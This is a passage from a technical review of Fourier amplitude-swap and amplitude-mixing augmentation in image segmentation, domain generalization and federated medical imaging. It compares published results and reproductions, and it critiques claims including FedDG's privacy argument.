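These few coefficients have a large effect because amplitudes are highest at low frequencies. If a picture follows the 1/f rule, every octave has the same energy, and an image 1024 pixels wide spans nine octaves, from 1 to 512 cycles. The smallest window has 0.04% of the coefficients but covers a little over three octaves, so it holds roughly a third of the picture's contrast energy or slightly more. The largest has 3.3% of the coefficients and covers about six and a half octaves, or roughly 70% of the energy. Every window includes the zero frequency, so even the smallest swap transfers the target's mean colour.

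The same β can refer to windows of different sizes. Yang and Soatto describe β = 1 as the full swap, but their formula already replaces every amplitude at β = 0.5, because frequencies only run up to half the image size. A program could also compute both half-widths from the shorter side of the image, in which case β = 0.01 would give an 11 × 11 square of 121 coefficients. Anyone who reuses a published β should first check how the released code defines the window.

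### Why larger windows damage the picture

As β grows, the new image looks more like the target but also shows visible artefacts, so Yang and Soatto keep β at or below 0.15. They show these artefacts, which have at least two causes, but don't explain them.

The first is the hard edge of the window, beyond which the swap changes nothing. Suppose the target's amplitudes are twice the source's everywhere inside the window. The new image is then the source plus a copy of it that contains only the window's frequencies. Because the copy's spectrum is cut off abruptly, a sharp step in the copy overshoots by about 9% of its height and has ripples on both sides, about 1/β pixels apart. At β = 0.01 the ripples are 100 pixels apart and look like uneven lighting, while at β = 0.09 they are 11 pixels apart and look like halos around cars and poles.

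The four-pixel strips show the start of this. If a = [0, 0, 0, 8] receives only the zero-frequency amplitude of b = [6, 4, 2, 0], it becomes [1, 1, 1, 9], an even brightening. If it also receives the amplitudes at k = 1 and k = 3, it becomes about [1, 2.17, 1, 7.83]. The second pixel, which is farthest from the peak if the strip wraps around, is now brighter than its neighbours, although all three were 0 in a.

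The other cause is the target image's content. A row of evenly spaced windows on a building produces tall peaks at a few frequencies. The swap strengthens the source's waves at those frequencies across the whole image, which can put faint stripes on the road and sky. A larger swap window includes more of these peaks.

Later methods soften the swap. Wang, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum-Based Augmented Fourier Domain Adaptation for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, replace each amplitude in the window with the blend (1 − α)A(x_s) + αA(x_t), which reduces the jump at the window's edge. If the target's amplitude is twice the source's, α = 0.5 multiplies the coefficient by 1.5 instead of 2. They also describe an earlier method, HCDG, that weights the spectrum with a Gaussian curve, giving the centre more weight than the margin. Averaging the amplitudes of several donor images can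 also soften the swap by shrinking peaks that belong to only one image.

### Entropy, averaging and pseudo-labels

Yang and Soatto's best result depends on three additions to the swap, all of which use the unlabelled target images in training.

The first is an entropy penalty. The network outputs a probability for each of 19 classes at every pixel of a target image. The entropy of these probabilities is 0 if one class has all the probability, and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 if all classes are equally likely. Training adds the penalty ρ(e) = (e² + 0.001²)² for a pixel with entropy e, at a weight of 0.005. This is almost equal to e⁴, so the penalty is about 10,000 times as large for an entropy of 1 as for an entropy of 0.1, and it acts mostly on uncertain pixels. The penalty pushes the network towards confident answers whether or not they are right.

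The second addition, multi-band transfer, averages the predictions of three networks trained separately with β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09. The networks had nearly equal overall scores but did best on different classes, which is when averaging helps.

The third is self-training. The averaged predictions on the target images become pseudo-labels, which the next round of training treats as true labels. Within each class, Yang and Soatto accept only predictions whose confidence is in the top 66% or above 0.9. They then retrain all three networks on the swapped source images and the pseudo-labelled target images, average their predictions again, and repeat the process once, training nine networks in total.

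### How much comes from the swap

The measure for GTA5 to Cityscapes is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average of the intersection over union of each class. A class's intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

With ResNet-101, a deeper version of the previous section's ResNet-18, the swap alone scored 44.64 at β = 0.09. The entropy penalty raised this to 45.01, averaging three networks raised it to 46.77, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 50.45. CyCADA, an adversarial method that translates the images with a trained network, scored 42.7. Yang and Soatto give an upper bound of 65.1, which they describe in the caption as training and testing on the source domain. This is probably a mistake, since a bound for Cityscapes has to come from Cityscapes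 labels.

So the swap alone beat CyCADA by about two points, and the additions contributed another 5.8, including 3.7 from self-training. It is harder to determine how much the swap itself added, because neither of their GTA5 tables includes a score for the baseline named in their introduction, a network trained on the unaltered source images. *Pulling Target to Source* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists a source-only score of 38.6 for the same type of network. This suggests that the swap added about six points, roughly as much as everything else combined. The estimate is rough because the source-only network may have had a different training schedule.

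The contributions of the swap, the averaging and self-training also can't be fully separated. Yang and Soatto report no run with self-training but without the swap, and their averaging depends on the diversity that different swap windows produce. One comparison shows that self-training needed the averaging, because the score of a single network trained on its own pseudo-labels rose only from 45.01 to 45.42.

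The headline figure also comes from averaging the predictions of three networks, which triples the computation at test time. The best single network reached 48.77, close to the 48.5 of BDL, an adversarial method with self-training that held the previous record.

On SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, a second synthetic-to-real test, the full FDA procedure scored 52.5 over 13 classes, against 51.4 for BDL. It did better than BDL on riders, bicycles and traffic signs, but appears to have done worse than no adaptation on at least one class. Its vegetation score was 61.7, against 79.2 for BDL and 74.8 for the source-only network that Wang, Shen and colleagues trained.

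### What a reproduction found

In *Reproducibility of "FDA"*, Issar, Mali and colleagues (2021) retrained the GTA5 networks with the original code. They scored both the last and the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from each run. The table compares their scores with the published ones.

| Stage (ResNet-101) | Yang and Soatto | Issar and colleagues, last checkpoint | Issar and colleagues, best checkpoint |
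|---|---|---|---|
| Swap alone, β = 0.09 | 44.64 | 42.62 | 42.62 |
| With entropy penalty, β = 0.09 | 45.01 | 41.35 | 42.84 |
| Average of three networks | 46.77 | 44.41 | 45.89 |
| Average after one round of self-training | 48.14 | 45.38 | 47.97 |
| Average after two rounds | 50.45 | 46.14 | 47.42 |

The results followed the same general pattern as the original. Averaging and the first round of self-training both helped, but the entropy penalty did not clearly help. The second round of self-training had added 2.3 points in the original, but here it added 0.8 points by one measure and lost 0.6 by the other. The swap alone scored about the same as CyCADA, whereas in the original it scored higher.

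Issar and colleagues conclude that they verified every claim they tested, which was all except those about SYNTHIA. Their results don't support the claim of a new record. Neither of their final ResNet-101 scores reaches BDL's 48.5. With VGG-16, an older and weaker network, they got 40.06 at best, against 42.2 in the original and 41.3 for BDL. The best-checkpoint scores are probably too high, because choosing a checkpoint by its mIoU requires labels from the target domain, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without.

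Part of the shortfall comes from one rare class, trains, on which the original ResNet-101 procedure scored 16.87 and the reproduction 0.12. Because mIoU weights all 19 classes equally, this difference lowers the reproduction's score by 0.9 points, over a third of the gap between the two class-by-class results. With VGG-16, trains account for about 70% of the gap. Issar and colleagues suspect that random cropping without a known seed and interrupted runs that lost the optimiser's state also contributed. A lead of one or two points over a rival method on this benchmark is therefore unreliable.

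In the original study, the network with β = 0.09 was the best of the three single networks before self-training and the worst after it, when β = 0.01 was best. Yang and Soatto suggest that a large window gives more varied images, which helps a network with no target labels, but also more artefacts, which bias the network once pseudo-labels are available. In the reproduction, β = 0.01 was already the best of the three before self-training, by more than a point. The initial differences in the original were under half a point, so the reversal there may be due to chance. In both studies, performance does not depend strongly on β within this range.

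The swap takes almost no computation, but the full procedure involves training nine ResNet-101 networks. Each took Issar and colleagues about 60 hours to train, so all nine would take around 540 hours if the later rounds take as long as the first.

### The swap in newer segmentation systems

Later synthetic-to-real segmentation methods have scored well above these results. Wang, Shen and colleagues report 68.3 on GTA5 to Cityscapes for DAFormer, a transformer network with self-training, and 75.9 for MIC, a later method in the same line of work. A DAFormer network trained on real Cityscapes labels scored 77.6. These results date from 2023 and may no longer be the best in 2026.

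In such systems the swap adds little on its own. Training DAFormer on swapped source images gave 68.8, a gain of 0.5 points, but results varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points between random seeds. Self-training on target images probably already teaches the network most of what the swap could.

The swap helped more as a component of another method. T2S-DA, a system by Wang, Shen and colleagues, passes a source image and its swapped version through the network. It trains the network to give each pixel in the swapped image internal features close to the source image's average for that pixel's class. The class of every pixel in the swapped image is known because the source image's label map remains valid after the swap. T2S-DA raised DAFormer's score from 68.3 to 70.0 and MIC's from 75.9 to 76.7.

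Even here, the gain may not come from the target's amplitudes. When Wang, Shen and colleagues replaced the swap with a Gaussian blur, which uses no target images, T2S-DA scored 69.5. It scored 69.0 with random colour changes and 69.2 with translation by CyCADA. One trained translation network did better than the swap, at 70.7. Most of the gain thus came from training the model to produce similar features when an image's appearance changes. The swap is one of several ways to change the appearance, and it needs little computation.

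### Scanners and hospitals

Medical imaging suits the method better in some respects. Two hospitals may photograph similar retinas with different cameras and lighting, and much of the difference between their images is in global brightness, colour and sharpness, which a single filter per channel can change. Labels are scarce because experts have to draw them, and the datasets are often too small to train a translation network.

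A common task is to outline the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the optic cup, the hollow inside the disc, because their shapes help doctors diagnose glaucoma. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, given here as a percentage.

Wang, Islam and colleagues add a curriculum to the swap. Their method, Curri-AFDA, starts with β at zero and enlarges the window during training, so that the source images gradually come to look more like the target images. It also applies random chains of ordinary augmentations, such as rotation and contrast changes. They chose the final β for each of their two tasks by tuning FDA with a fixed window, which gave 0.006 for retinas and 1.0, the whole spectrum, for cell nuclei in tissue slides.

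A β of 0.006 rounds down to two cycles in each direction on a 384 × 384 image, so the swap changes only 25 of 147,456 coefficients. On the 224 × 224 images used for the second network, it changes nine. The smooth curriculum for retinas therefore has at most three windows: the mean colour alone, a 3 × 3 square and a 5 × 5 square. Any benefit must come from these few steps or from the added augmentations.

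On the target hospital's retinas, a U-Net, a standard medical segmentation network, scored 70.3 without adaptation, 79.5 with FDA and 80.4 with the better version of Curri-AFDA. On nuclei, its score rose from 13.2 to 44.2 with FDA and 50.6 with Curri-AFDA, but the test set had only ten images from the target laboratory. Nuclei needed the whole spectrum, perhaps because slides from different laboratories differ in sharpness and fine grain as well as in stain colour.

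Adapting to one hospital can affect performance at another. On a retina dataset not used in training, FDA lowered the score of Swin-UNet, a transformer version of U-Net, from 84.3 to 71.0. It raised U-Net's score on the same dataset from 61.7 to 85.7. Such large effects in opposite directions suggest that individual results on such small datasets are unstable.

Swapping amplitudes has trouble when the two domains are different kinds of scan, such as computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which differ in which tissues appear bright. The swap multiplies every Fourier coefficient by a positive number, so by Parseval's theorem the new image always correlates positively with the old one. The swap can therefore change the strength of the contrast but can't reverse it throughout the image.

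Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *FVP*, assume that the source images are no longer available, for instance for privacy reasons, and that regulations forbid any change to the trained network. Their method learns a visual prompt, a fixed pattern that it adds to every target image before passing the image to the frozen network. The pattern consists of a 32 × 32 block of low frequencies, each with a real and an imaginary part, for a total of 2,048 learnable numbers. The methods they compare it with adjust about 40 million or more. They train the prompt with pseudo-labels from the frozen network, filtered for reliability.

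The prompt breaks the rule that phase must stay intact, because adding a pattern to an image changes both its amplitude and phase spectra. Wang, Cheng and colleagues report that this worked better than changing the amplitude alone. The pattern need not blur the outlines of organs, because it contains only broad light and dark areas, which leave sharp edges in place.

For abdominal organs, a network trained on CT scans had an average Dice score of 51.7% on MRI scans, and the prompt raised it to 73.3%. Most of the gain came from the spleen, whose score rose from 0.9% to 60.5%. For heart structures, the prompt raised the score only from 41.2% to 47.6%, far below the 86.9% of a network trained with MRI labels. The prompt is the same for all images, so it can't adapt to each one.

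*DDS-UDA* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses amplitude transfer for optic disc and cup segmentation, but in the opposite direction, giving target images the amplitudes of the source domain. A teacher network predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for the restyled target image, which resembles the labelled source images. A student network learns to make the same predictions from the original target image. Artefacts from the restyling can still cause errors in the pseudo-labels, but the student does not have to train on images that contain those artefacts.

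The source amplitudes are averaged over a training batch of eight images to reduce the influence of noise or oddities in any one image. Oppenheim and Lim similarly combined a picture's phase with the average amplitude of five others. The printed formula uses the averaged amplitudes wherever a "zero-centered" mask equals 0. The method therefore replaces low frequencies, as FDA does, if "zero-centered" means that the mask has zeros in the middle, but high frequencies if it means a window of ones centred on the zero frequency.

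Xiao and colleagues tested on four retina datasets, using each in turn as the target and the other three as sources. Their tables include a source-only score, which the original FDA tables lack. FDA improved the Dice score for both the disc and the cup on all four datasets, by an average of 2.0 points for the disc and 3.0 for the cup. DDS-UDA did better than FDA. On the first dataset it scored 87.5 for the cup, compared with 84.3 for FDA, 82.2 without adaptation and 87.8 for a network trained on the target's own labels. DDS-UDA also cuts and pastes regions between source and target images, so the averaged amplitudes account for only part of its improvement.

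The Hausdorff distance reflects the largest gaps between the predicted and true outlines. FDA reduced it in five of the eight comparisons and increased it slightly in the other three, so its better overlap did not always come with a more accurate boundary.

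## Mixing amplitudes between training images

Fourier domain adaptation copies amplitudes from target images, but in domain generalization no target images are available during training. A network may train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then be tested on sketches, in which case no training image can supply a sketch's amplitudes. Xu and colleagues' method, FACT (Fourier Augmented Co-Teacher), instead varies the amplitudes of the training images so much that the network should stop relying on them, whatever the target looks like.

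The augmentation in FACT is amplitude mix. It pairs an image x with a second image x′, chosen at random from all the source domains, and averages their amplitudes:

Â = (1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · A(x′).

The weight λ is a uniform random number between 0 and a fixed maximum η. The average covers the whole spectrum rather than a window within it. The new image keeps the phase and label of x. The second image's amplitude is mixed with that of x in the same way, so each pair yields two original and two altered images for training.

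### The mix as a pixel average

The inverse Fourier transform is linear, which means that the transform of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the transforms. Applied to amplitude mix, this gives

x̂ = F⁻¹[ ((1 − λ)A(x) + λA(x′)) · e^(iP(x)) ]
= (1 − λ) · F⁻¹[ A(x) · e^(iP(x)) ] + λ · F⁻¹[ A(x′) · e^(iP(x)) ]
= (1 − λ) · x + λ · x_swap,

where x_swap is x with the full amplitude spectrum of x′. Amplitude mix is therefore a cross-fade, pixel by pixel, between an image and its fully swapped version. For the four-pixel strips, the full swap turned a = [0, 0, 0, 8] into [2, 1.17, 2, 6.83]. Mixing with λ = 0.5 gives [1, 0.59, 1, 7.41], which is halfway between the two at every pixel.

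With η = 1, the swapped version has an average weight of one half and sometimes replaces the original almost completely, while with η = 0.2 its weight never exceeds 0.2. A smaller weight also reduces clipping. If a pixel in the swapped version exceeds the valid range by 40 grey levels, the same pixel in a mix with λ = 0.2 exceeds it by at most 8.

Even a small λ can change some frequencies a lot. The mix multiplies each Fourier coefficient of x by 1 − λ + λA(x′)/A(x). For λ = 0.2, this factor is never below 0.8, but it reaches 2.8 where the second image, x′, has ten times the amplitude of x. Regular patterns in x′ can therefore still leave stripes, as in a swap.

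Xu and colleagues took the idea from Mixup, a common augmentation that averages two images and their labels. A half-and-half Mixup of a dog and a guitar shows both faintly, and its label is half dog and half guitar. In amplitude mix, the two averaged images both have the phase of x, the dog image, so their edges mostly coincide. The guitar doesn't appear, so the label can stay entirely "dog".

Mixup also loses contrast, because waves of the same frequency in two unrelated images are usually out of step and partly cancel. Amplitude mix adds them in step, so nothing cancels. An even Mixup of the strips a and b = [6, 4, 2, 0] is [3, 2, 1, 4], which has a variance of 1.25. The amplitude mix has a variance of 8.1, between the variances of a (12) and b (5).

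Xu and colleagues print a minus sign in the phase exponent, which would flip this averaged strip and move its peak from the last pixel to the second.

### The teacher and the consistency loss

A network can correctly label both the original and altered versions of an image but still assign different probabilities to the other classes. In Xu and colleagues' example, it may learn from the original images that horses resemble giraffes more than houses, and learn something different from the altered ones. FACT adds a consistency loss to reduce such differences.

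The loss compares the network in training, the student, with a slowly changing copy of it, the teacher. After each training step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← m · θ_teacher + (1 − m) · θ_student, with m = 0.9995.

The teacher is thus a running average of the student's weights over roughly the last 2,000 steps, and it receives no gradient. Xu and colleagues use it because an averaged network gives steadier predictions for the student to match.

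Both networks process the original image x and the altered image x̂. Before turning the class scores into probabilities, FACT divides them by a temperature of 10. If one class leads another by 5 points, its odds against the other drop from about 148 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, so the less likely classes count for much more in the comparison. The full loss is

L = L_cls(x) + L_cls(x̂) + β · [ KL(student(x̂) ‖ teacher(x)) + KL(student(x) ‖ teacher(x̂)) ],

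where L_cls is the usual classification loss and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The student's prediction for the altered image has to match the teacher's for the original, and vice versa.

The weight β is 2 for PACS and the digit datasets and 200 for OfficeHome. Unless the code compensates, a temperature of 10 shrinks the gradient of such a loss by a factor of about 100, which offsets much of the larger weight.

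### What mixing adds on PACS

Xu and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on three domains of PACS and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each held-out domain, averaged over three runs. "Consistency only" means training with the teacher and the two-way loss but without changing the amplitudes, so the two versions of an image differ only in random cropping, flipping and colour changes.

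| Training | Art | Cartoons | Photos | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.63 | 76.77 | 95.85 | 69.50 | 79.94 |
| Amplitude mix only | 83.90 | 76.95 | 95.55 | 77.36 | 83.44 |
| Consistency only | 82.68 | 78.06 | 95.35 | 74.76 | 82.71 |
| FACT (both) | 85.37 | 78.38 | 95.15 | 79.15 | 84.51 |

Amplitude mix alone adds 3.5 points, almost all of it on art and sketches rather than cartoons and photographs. The consistency loss alone adds 2.8 points, which is a lot for a method that doesn't change the Fourier spectrum. The two gains overlap, so mixing adds 1.8 points on top of the consistency loss, and the consistency loss adds 1.1 on top of mixing. The 1.1-point gain depends on every part of the loss. Without the teacher, or with only one of the two comparisons, the average is between 83.67 and 83.84.

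Xu and colleagues write that FACT improves on the baseline by 7.52 points on art, 3.52 on cartoons and 11.41 on sketches, but their table shows gains of 7.74, 1.61 and 9.65.

FACT also raised the average with other networks, from 84.08 to 88.15 with the deeper ResNet-50 and from 72.52 to 76.85 with the older AlexNet. It is less clear whether FACT set a record on ResNet-18. RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, had a published score of 85.15, above FACT's 84.51. Xu and colleagues reran RSC's code, got 82.40, and compared FACT with that. Since the rerun scored almost three points below RSC's published result, FACT's score needs independent reruns too.

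### Which change of amplitude works best

Xu and colleagues also replaced amplitude mix with other amplitude changes. The partial swap uses a low-frequency window like Yang and Soatto's, with a size setting of 0.09, and the full swap exchanges the whole amplitude spectrum. Amplitude noise multiplies each amplitude by 1 + n, where n is Gaussian noise, so it needs no second image. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, with and without the consistency loss.

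| Change of amplitude | Without consistency loss | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.94 | 82.71 |
| Partial swap | 82.34 | 82.67 |
| Full swap | 82.80 | 83.39 |
| Amplitude noise (strength 0.7) | 83.40 | 84.02 |
| Amplitude mix | 83.44 | 84.51 |

According to Xu and colleagues, the partial swap leaves the network free to overfit the middle and high frequencies, while the full swap is too aggressive. The scores fit this explanation, but without the consistency loss they are only weak evidence that the full swap is too aggressive. In that setting, mixing leads the full swap by only 0.64 points, and the full swap's accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the three runs. With the consistency loss, the lead is 1.12 points and the runs vary less. The partial swap gives no improvement over the consistency loss alone.

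More surprisingly, random noise with no donor image does as well as mixing when there is no consistency loss. Mixing is 3.2 points better on art but 2.9 points worse on sketches. Noise this strong makes a few multipliers negative, which shifts the corresponding waves by 180 degrees, so this variant doesn't completely preserve the phase.

Another test restricted which domain the second image came from. FACT scored 84.31 when both images came from the same domain, 84.17 when they came from different domains, and 84.51 with no restriction. Varying the amplitudes seems to matter, but where the new ones come from seems to make hardly any difference. If FACT worked by showing the network photographs in the style of paintings, second images from other domains should have helped more.

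### Digits, household objects and the choice of η

Digits-DG consists of four datasets of handwritten, printed and photographed digits. FACT averaged 81.5, compared with 73.7 for the baseline. The largest gains were on synthetic digits (from 78.6 to 90.3) and house numbers (from 61.7 to 72.4). Xu and colleagues took the baseline score from an earlier paper and didn't test the parts of FACT separately on digits, so some of the gain may come from differences in training.

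On OfficeHome, FACT raised accuracy from 64.72% to 66.56%, but only after Xu and colleagues cut η from 1.0 to 0.2. The next table shows the effect of η with the consistency loss enabled.

| η | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mixing) | 82.71 | 65.81 |
| 0.2 | 82.86 | 66.56 |
| 0.4 | 83.48 | 66.20 |
| 0.6 | 84.14 | 65.58 |
| 0.8 | 84.10 | 64.94 |
| 1.0 | 84.51 | 64.56 |

On OfficeHome, the consistency loss alone provides 1.09 points of the 1.84-point gain, and mixing provides the other 0.75. At η = 1.0, the best value for PACS, FACT does slightly worse than the baseline. Xu and colleagues think such strong augmentation constrains the network too much when the domains differ as little as OfficeHome's do. OfficeHome's 65 classes could also be harder to tell apart without amplitude than the seven in PACS.

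The best η depends on how far the target domain is from the training domains, which nobody knows beforehand in domain generalization. In each sweep, the value that Xu and colleagues adopted for η, β, the temperature or m is the one with the highest accuracy on the held-out domains, so their scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The problem is minor on PACS, where any η of 0.4 or more gives an accuracy of at least 83.48%, but on OfficeHome a poor choice of η removes the gain.

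### Does mixing drive the amplitude weights to zero?

Xu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that changing the amplitude makes a network rely on phase. Suppose the network computes features h(x) and a final linear layer W turns them into class scores. Let g be a random augmentation and h̄ the average of the features over all augmented versions of x. A second-order Taylor expansion of the average loss around h̄ gives

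E[ ℓ(Wᵀh(g(x)), y) ] ≈ ℓ(Wᵀh̄, y) + ½ · E[ ΔᵀHΔ ], with Δ = Wᵀ(h̄ − h(g(x))).

The first-order term is zero because Δ averages to zero. H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores. For the standard classification loss, ΔᵀHΔ is never negative, so the second term penalizes class scores that vary under augmentation. With two classes and one feature of variance σ², the penalty is ½ · p(1 − p) · w²σ², where p is the predicted probability of one class and w is the difference between the two classes' weights. The penalty for giving a feature weight therefore increases with the feature's variance.

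Next, they assume two kinds of features: phase features h_p, which the augmentation changes by less than a small number ζ, and amplitude features h_a, which it changes by more than ε, where ε is at least ζ. They conclude that the weights on the amplitude features go to zero.

The expansion is sound, but it applies to any augmentation. Random colour changes, for example, would penalise colour-sensitive features in the same way. The argument is specific to phase and amplitude only because it assumes that the features already separate into phase features and amplitude features, and Xu and colleagues give no evidence that they do.

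The simplest features of a convolutional network don't separate into amplitude features and phase features. Let q(x) be the output of a linear edge detector at one place in the image. By the pixel-average identity, its output on the mixed image is (1 − λ) · q(x) + λ · q(x_swap). This output generally changes with the donor's amplitude, but it also depends on phase, because the detector responds to an edge at a particular place. Later layers may learn features that barely change under mixing, but that would need to be proved for the argument to hold.

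The condition on amplitude features also can't hold for every augmented image. As λ approaches zero, the mixed image approaches the original, so the change in any continuous feature becomes smaller than any fixed ε. The penalty also depends on variance, so it would be zero even for a large change if the augmentation always shifted the feature by the same amount.

The penalty shrinks a weight but doesn't necessarily remove it. If a feature helps to predict the label, keeping part of its weight helps reduce the prediction loss, and the penalty fades as p approaches 0 or 1. The argument makes it plausible that mixing reduces a network's dependence on features that are sensitive to amplitude, but it doesn't show that their weights vanish. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the weights.

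### Sharing spectra between hospitals

In federated learning, several hospitals train one network without pooling their images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data, and a central server averages the copies, giving more weight to those trained on larger datasets. Ordinary amplitude mixing between hospitals is impossible in this setting because no hospital has access to another's images.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FedDG*, get around this by sharing only the amplitudes. Every hospital puts the amplitude spectra of all its training images into a common bank and keeps the phases to itself. For each local image, the method draws one spectrum from every other hospital and mixes it in:

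Â = M · [ (1 − λ)A(x) + λA(x′) ] + (1 − M) · A(x).

M is the low-frequency mask from Yang and Soatto's method, and λ is random, between 0 and 1. With six hospitals, each image gets five altered versions, all with the original's label map. (In a preprint of the paper, Liu and colleagues print a different formula, which multiplies the amplitudes outside the window by 1 − λ and so deletes all fine detail at λ = 1. The conference version corrects it.)

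The training procedure makes a trial update on the original image, measures how well the updated network does on the altered versions, and uses the result to adjust the weights from before the trial. This is meant to make what the network learns from one hospital's images useful for images that look different. Another loss term separates the features at an organ's boundary from those of the background just outside it, because errors at unseen hospitals often occur there. Liu and colleagues tested the method on four retina datasets and six prostate MRI datasets and report better results than earlier methods.

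FedDG also claims that sharing the spectra causes no privacy leak, since "the raw images cannot be reconstructed with the amplitude spectrum alone". This is too strong, because recovering an image from its amplitudes is an established problem called phase retrieval. *PR-DAD* (2022) describes it as ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a unique answer. The classical algorithms start with a guessed image, then alternate between imposing the known amplitudes and correcting the pixels, for example by removing negative values. According to *Phase Retrieval Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), these algorithms need oversampled amplitudes in practice, such as those of an image padded with zeros. FedDG shares the spectrum of the unpadded image, which makes recovery harder.

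Neural networks can partly make up for the missing data by learning what the images usually look like. *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks* (Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling, 2021) reconstructed images from amplitudes that were not oversampled, using four datasets of small greyscale images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing. These images are much simpler than medical scans, so the result doesn't prove that an attacker could recover a retinal image. But every hospital in the federation has similar scans to train such a network on, and many scans have a black border, which acts as a kind of padding.

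An image has the same amplitude spectrum when it is shifted with wrap-around or rotated by 180 degrees, so phase retrieval may recover a shifted or rotated copy. These ambiguities do not protect patients, because such a copy of a retinal image still shows the patient's blood vessels.

An attacker who has a copy of a patient's scan can compute its amplitude spectrum and look for it in the bank, without reconstructing anything. An exact match would be strong evidence that the hospital used this scan, and would reveal which hospital treated the patient. The spectra may also contain medical information. Amplitude can reveal the size of a structure, as it does for a Gaussian spot, and the size of the optic cup relative to the disc is a sign of glaucoma, so a classifier trained on the spectra might pick up hints of the disease.

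Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee by limiting how much any single image can affect what a hospital releases. *FedUDG* (2026) points out that similar methods, which share feature means and variances or other summaries of style, typically give no such guarantee. FedDG doesn't either, and it shares a full spectrum for every image instead of a summary. Its formula uses only the donor's amplitudes inside the window, so hospitals could upload just those. This would withhold most of the fine detail, though an exact match would still be possible.

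### Detecting objects in bad weather

Amplitude mixing also works with a single source domain, since both images can come from that domain. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) apply it in *FOUND* to object detection, where a network draws a box around each object and names it. They train on 19,395 driving scenes from clear days and test on night, rain and fog scenes.

The method builds on CLIP the Gap, a detector that uses text descriptions of weather and lighting to prepare for unseen conditions. The method adds amplitude mix and a loss that pulls each object's features towards the average direction for its class. The table gives mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. The "share mixed" is the probability that a training image has its amplitude changed.

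| Share mixed | Class-direction loss | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 51.3 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 38.5 |
| 100% | no | 51.7 | 35.9 | 34.4 | 20.0 | 33.2 |
| 100% | yes | 52.2 | 36.0 | 33.4 | 18.3 | 35.2 |
| 50% | yes | 53.5 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 |

Mixing every image helped in rain but lowered the score by 5.3 points in fog. Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to a collapse of the network's features under strong augmentation. Mixing would not help with fog because the mixed amplitude at every frequency lies between those of two clear-day images, so it can't produce the low contrast of a foggy scene. Fog also obscures distant objects more than near ones, which a single filter over the whole image can't imitate. These limitations don't explain why the score fell so far.

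Mixing only half the images brought the fog score back to 38.9 and gave the best result in every condition. This change brings FOUND closer to FACT, which trains on equal numbers of original and altered images. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider the randomness decisive. They may be right, since the class-direction loss slightly lowered the average over the four unseen conditions when they mixed every image. But they report no test that mixes half the images without that loss, so the loss's contribution to the final score is unknown.

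### Learning from a few labels

*SemAlign* (Fernando, Kailainathan et al., 2026) uses amplitude changes when most of the training images have no label. It builds on FixMatch, which predicts the class of a slightly altered image and, if the prediction is confident enough, uses it as the label for a strongly altered version of the same image. FixMatch thus encourages the same kind of agreement as FACT's consistency loss, and it needs a strong alteration that preserves the object.

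SemAlign adds three alterations to the usual image augmentations. The first swaps an image's amplitude for one from a bank of recently processed images. The second replaces the image with its phase-only version. The third reduces texture without a Fourier transform, by using fewer colours and smoothing everything except the edges. Unlike FedDG's bank, SemAlign's stays on one computer and only supplies amplitudes for the swap.

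On PACS with ten labelled images per class, FixMatch scored 77.1 and the complete SemAlign 81.8. Adding the three alterations to a partly improved version of FixMatch raised accuracy from 78.3 to 79.5. Fernando and colleagues tested the three only together, so it is unknown how much of this 1.2-point gain came from the amplitude changes. Most of the rest of SemAlign's improvement over FixMatch came from aligning the image features with text descriptions of the classes.

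Training with the alterations is also fairly fast. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 60 seconds with SemAlign and 39 with FixMatch. StyleMatch, a competing method that changes the style of images with a neural network, took 98 seconds and scored 79.7 in the same test.

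## Recombining the amplitude of one image with the phase of another

Amplitude-phase recombination (APR), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces an image's whole amplitude spectrum, whereas amplitude mix keeps part of it. APR has the same aim as FACT, but Chen and colleagues train a network on a single dataset and test it on corrupted images, images of classes it never learned, and images that an attacker has altered.

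### Two sources of amplitude

APR-P, the version for pairs, takes the amplitude from another training image. For an image x_i with label y_i and a partner x_j, the new image is

x̂_i = F⁻¹[ A(x_j) · e^(iP(x_i)) ],

and it keeps the label y_i. To find partners, the program shuffles a minibatch, the group of images in one training step, and pairs each image with the one that lands in its place. On average, one image per minibatch lands in its own place and stays unchanged, whatever the batch size. APR-P is amplitude mix with λ fixed at 1.

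APR-S, the version for single images, makes two randomly altered views of the same image and joins the phase of one view to the amplitude of the other. The alterations come from AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of an image. Chen and colleagues use nine alterations: autocontrast, equalize, posterize (fewer brightness levels), solarize (inverting the brightest pixels), rotation, and shearing and shifting along each axis. They leave out Cutout, which blanks out a random square, and changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, because these may overlap with the test corruptions.

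The second view shows the same scene, so its amplitudes are usually much closer to the original's than another image's would be. Shifting the second view makes almost no difference, because a shift mainly changes the phase. Rotating it, however, rotates its amplitude spectrum by the same angle. If the view is rotated by 20 degrees, the amplitudes of an upright lamp post's waves move to waves tilted by 20 degrees. In the recombined image, the post fades and faint patterns at that tilt become stronger.

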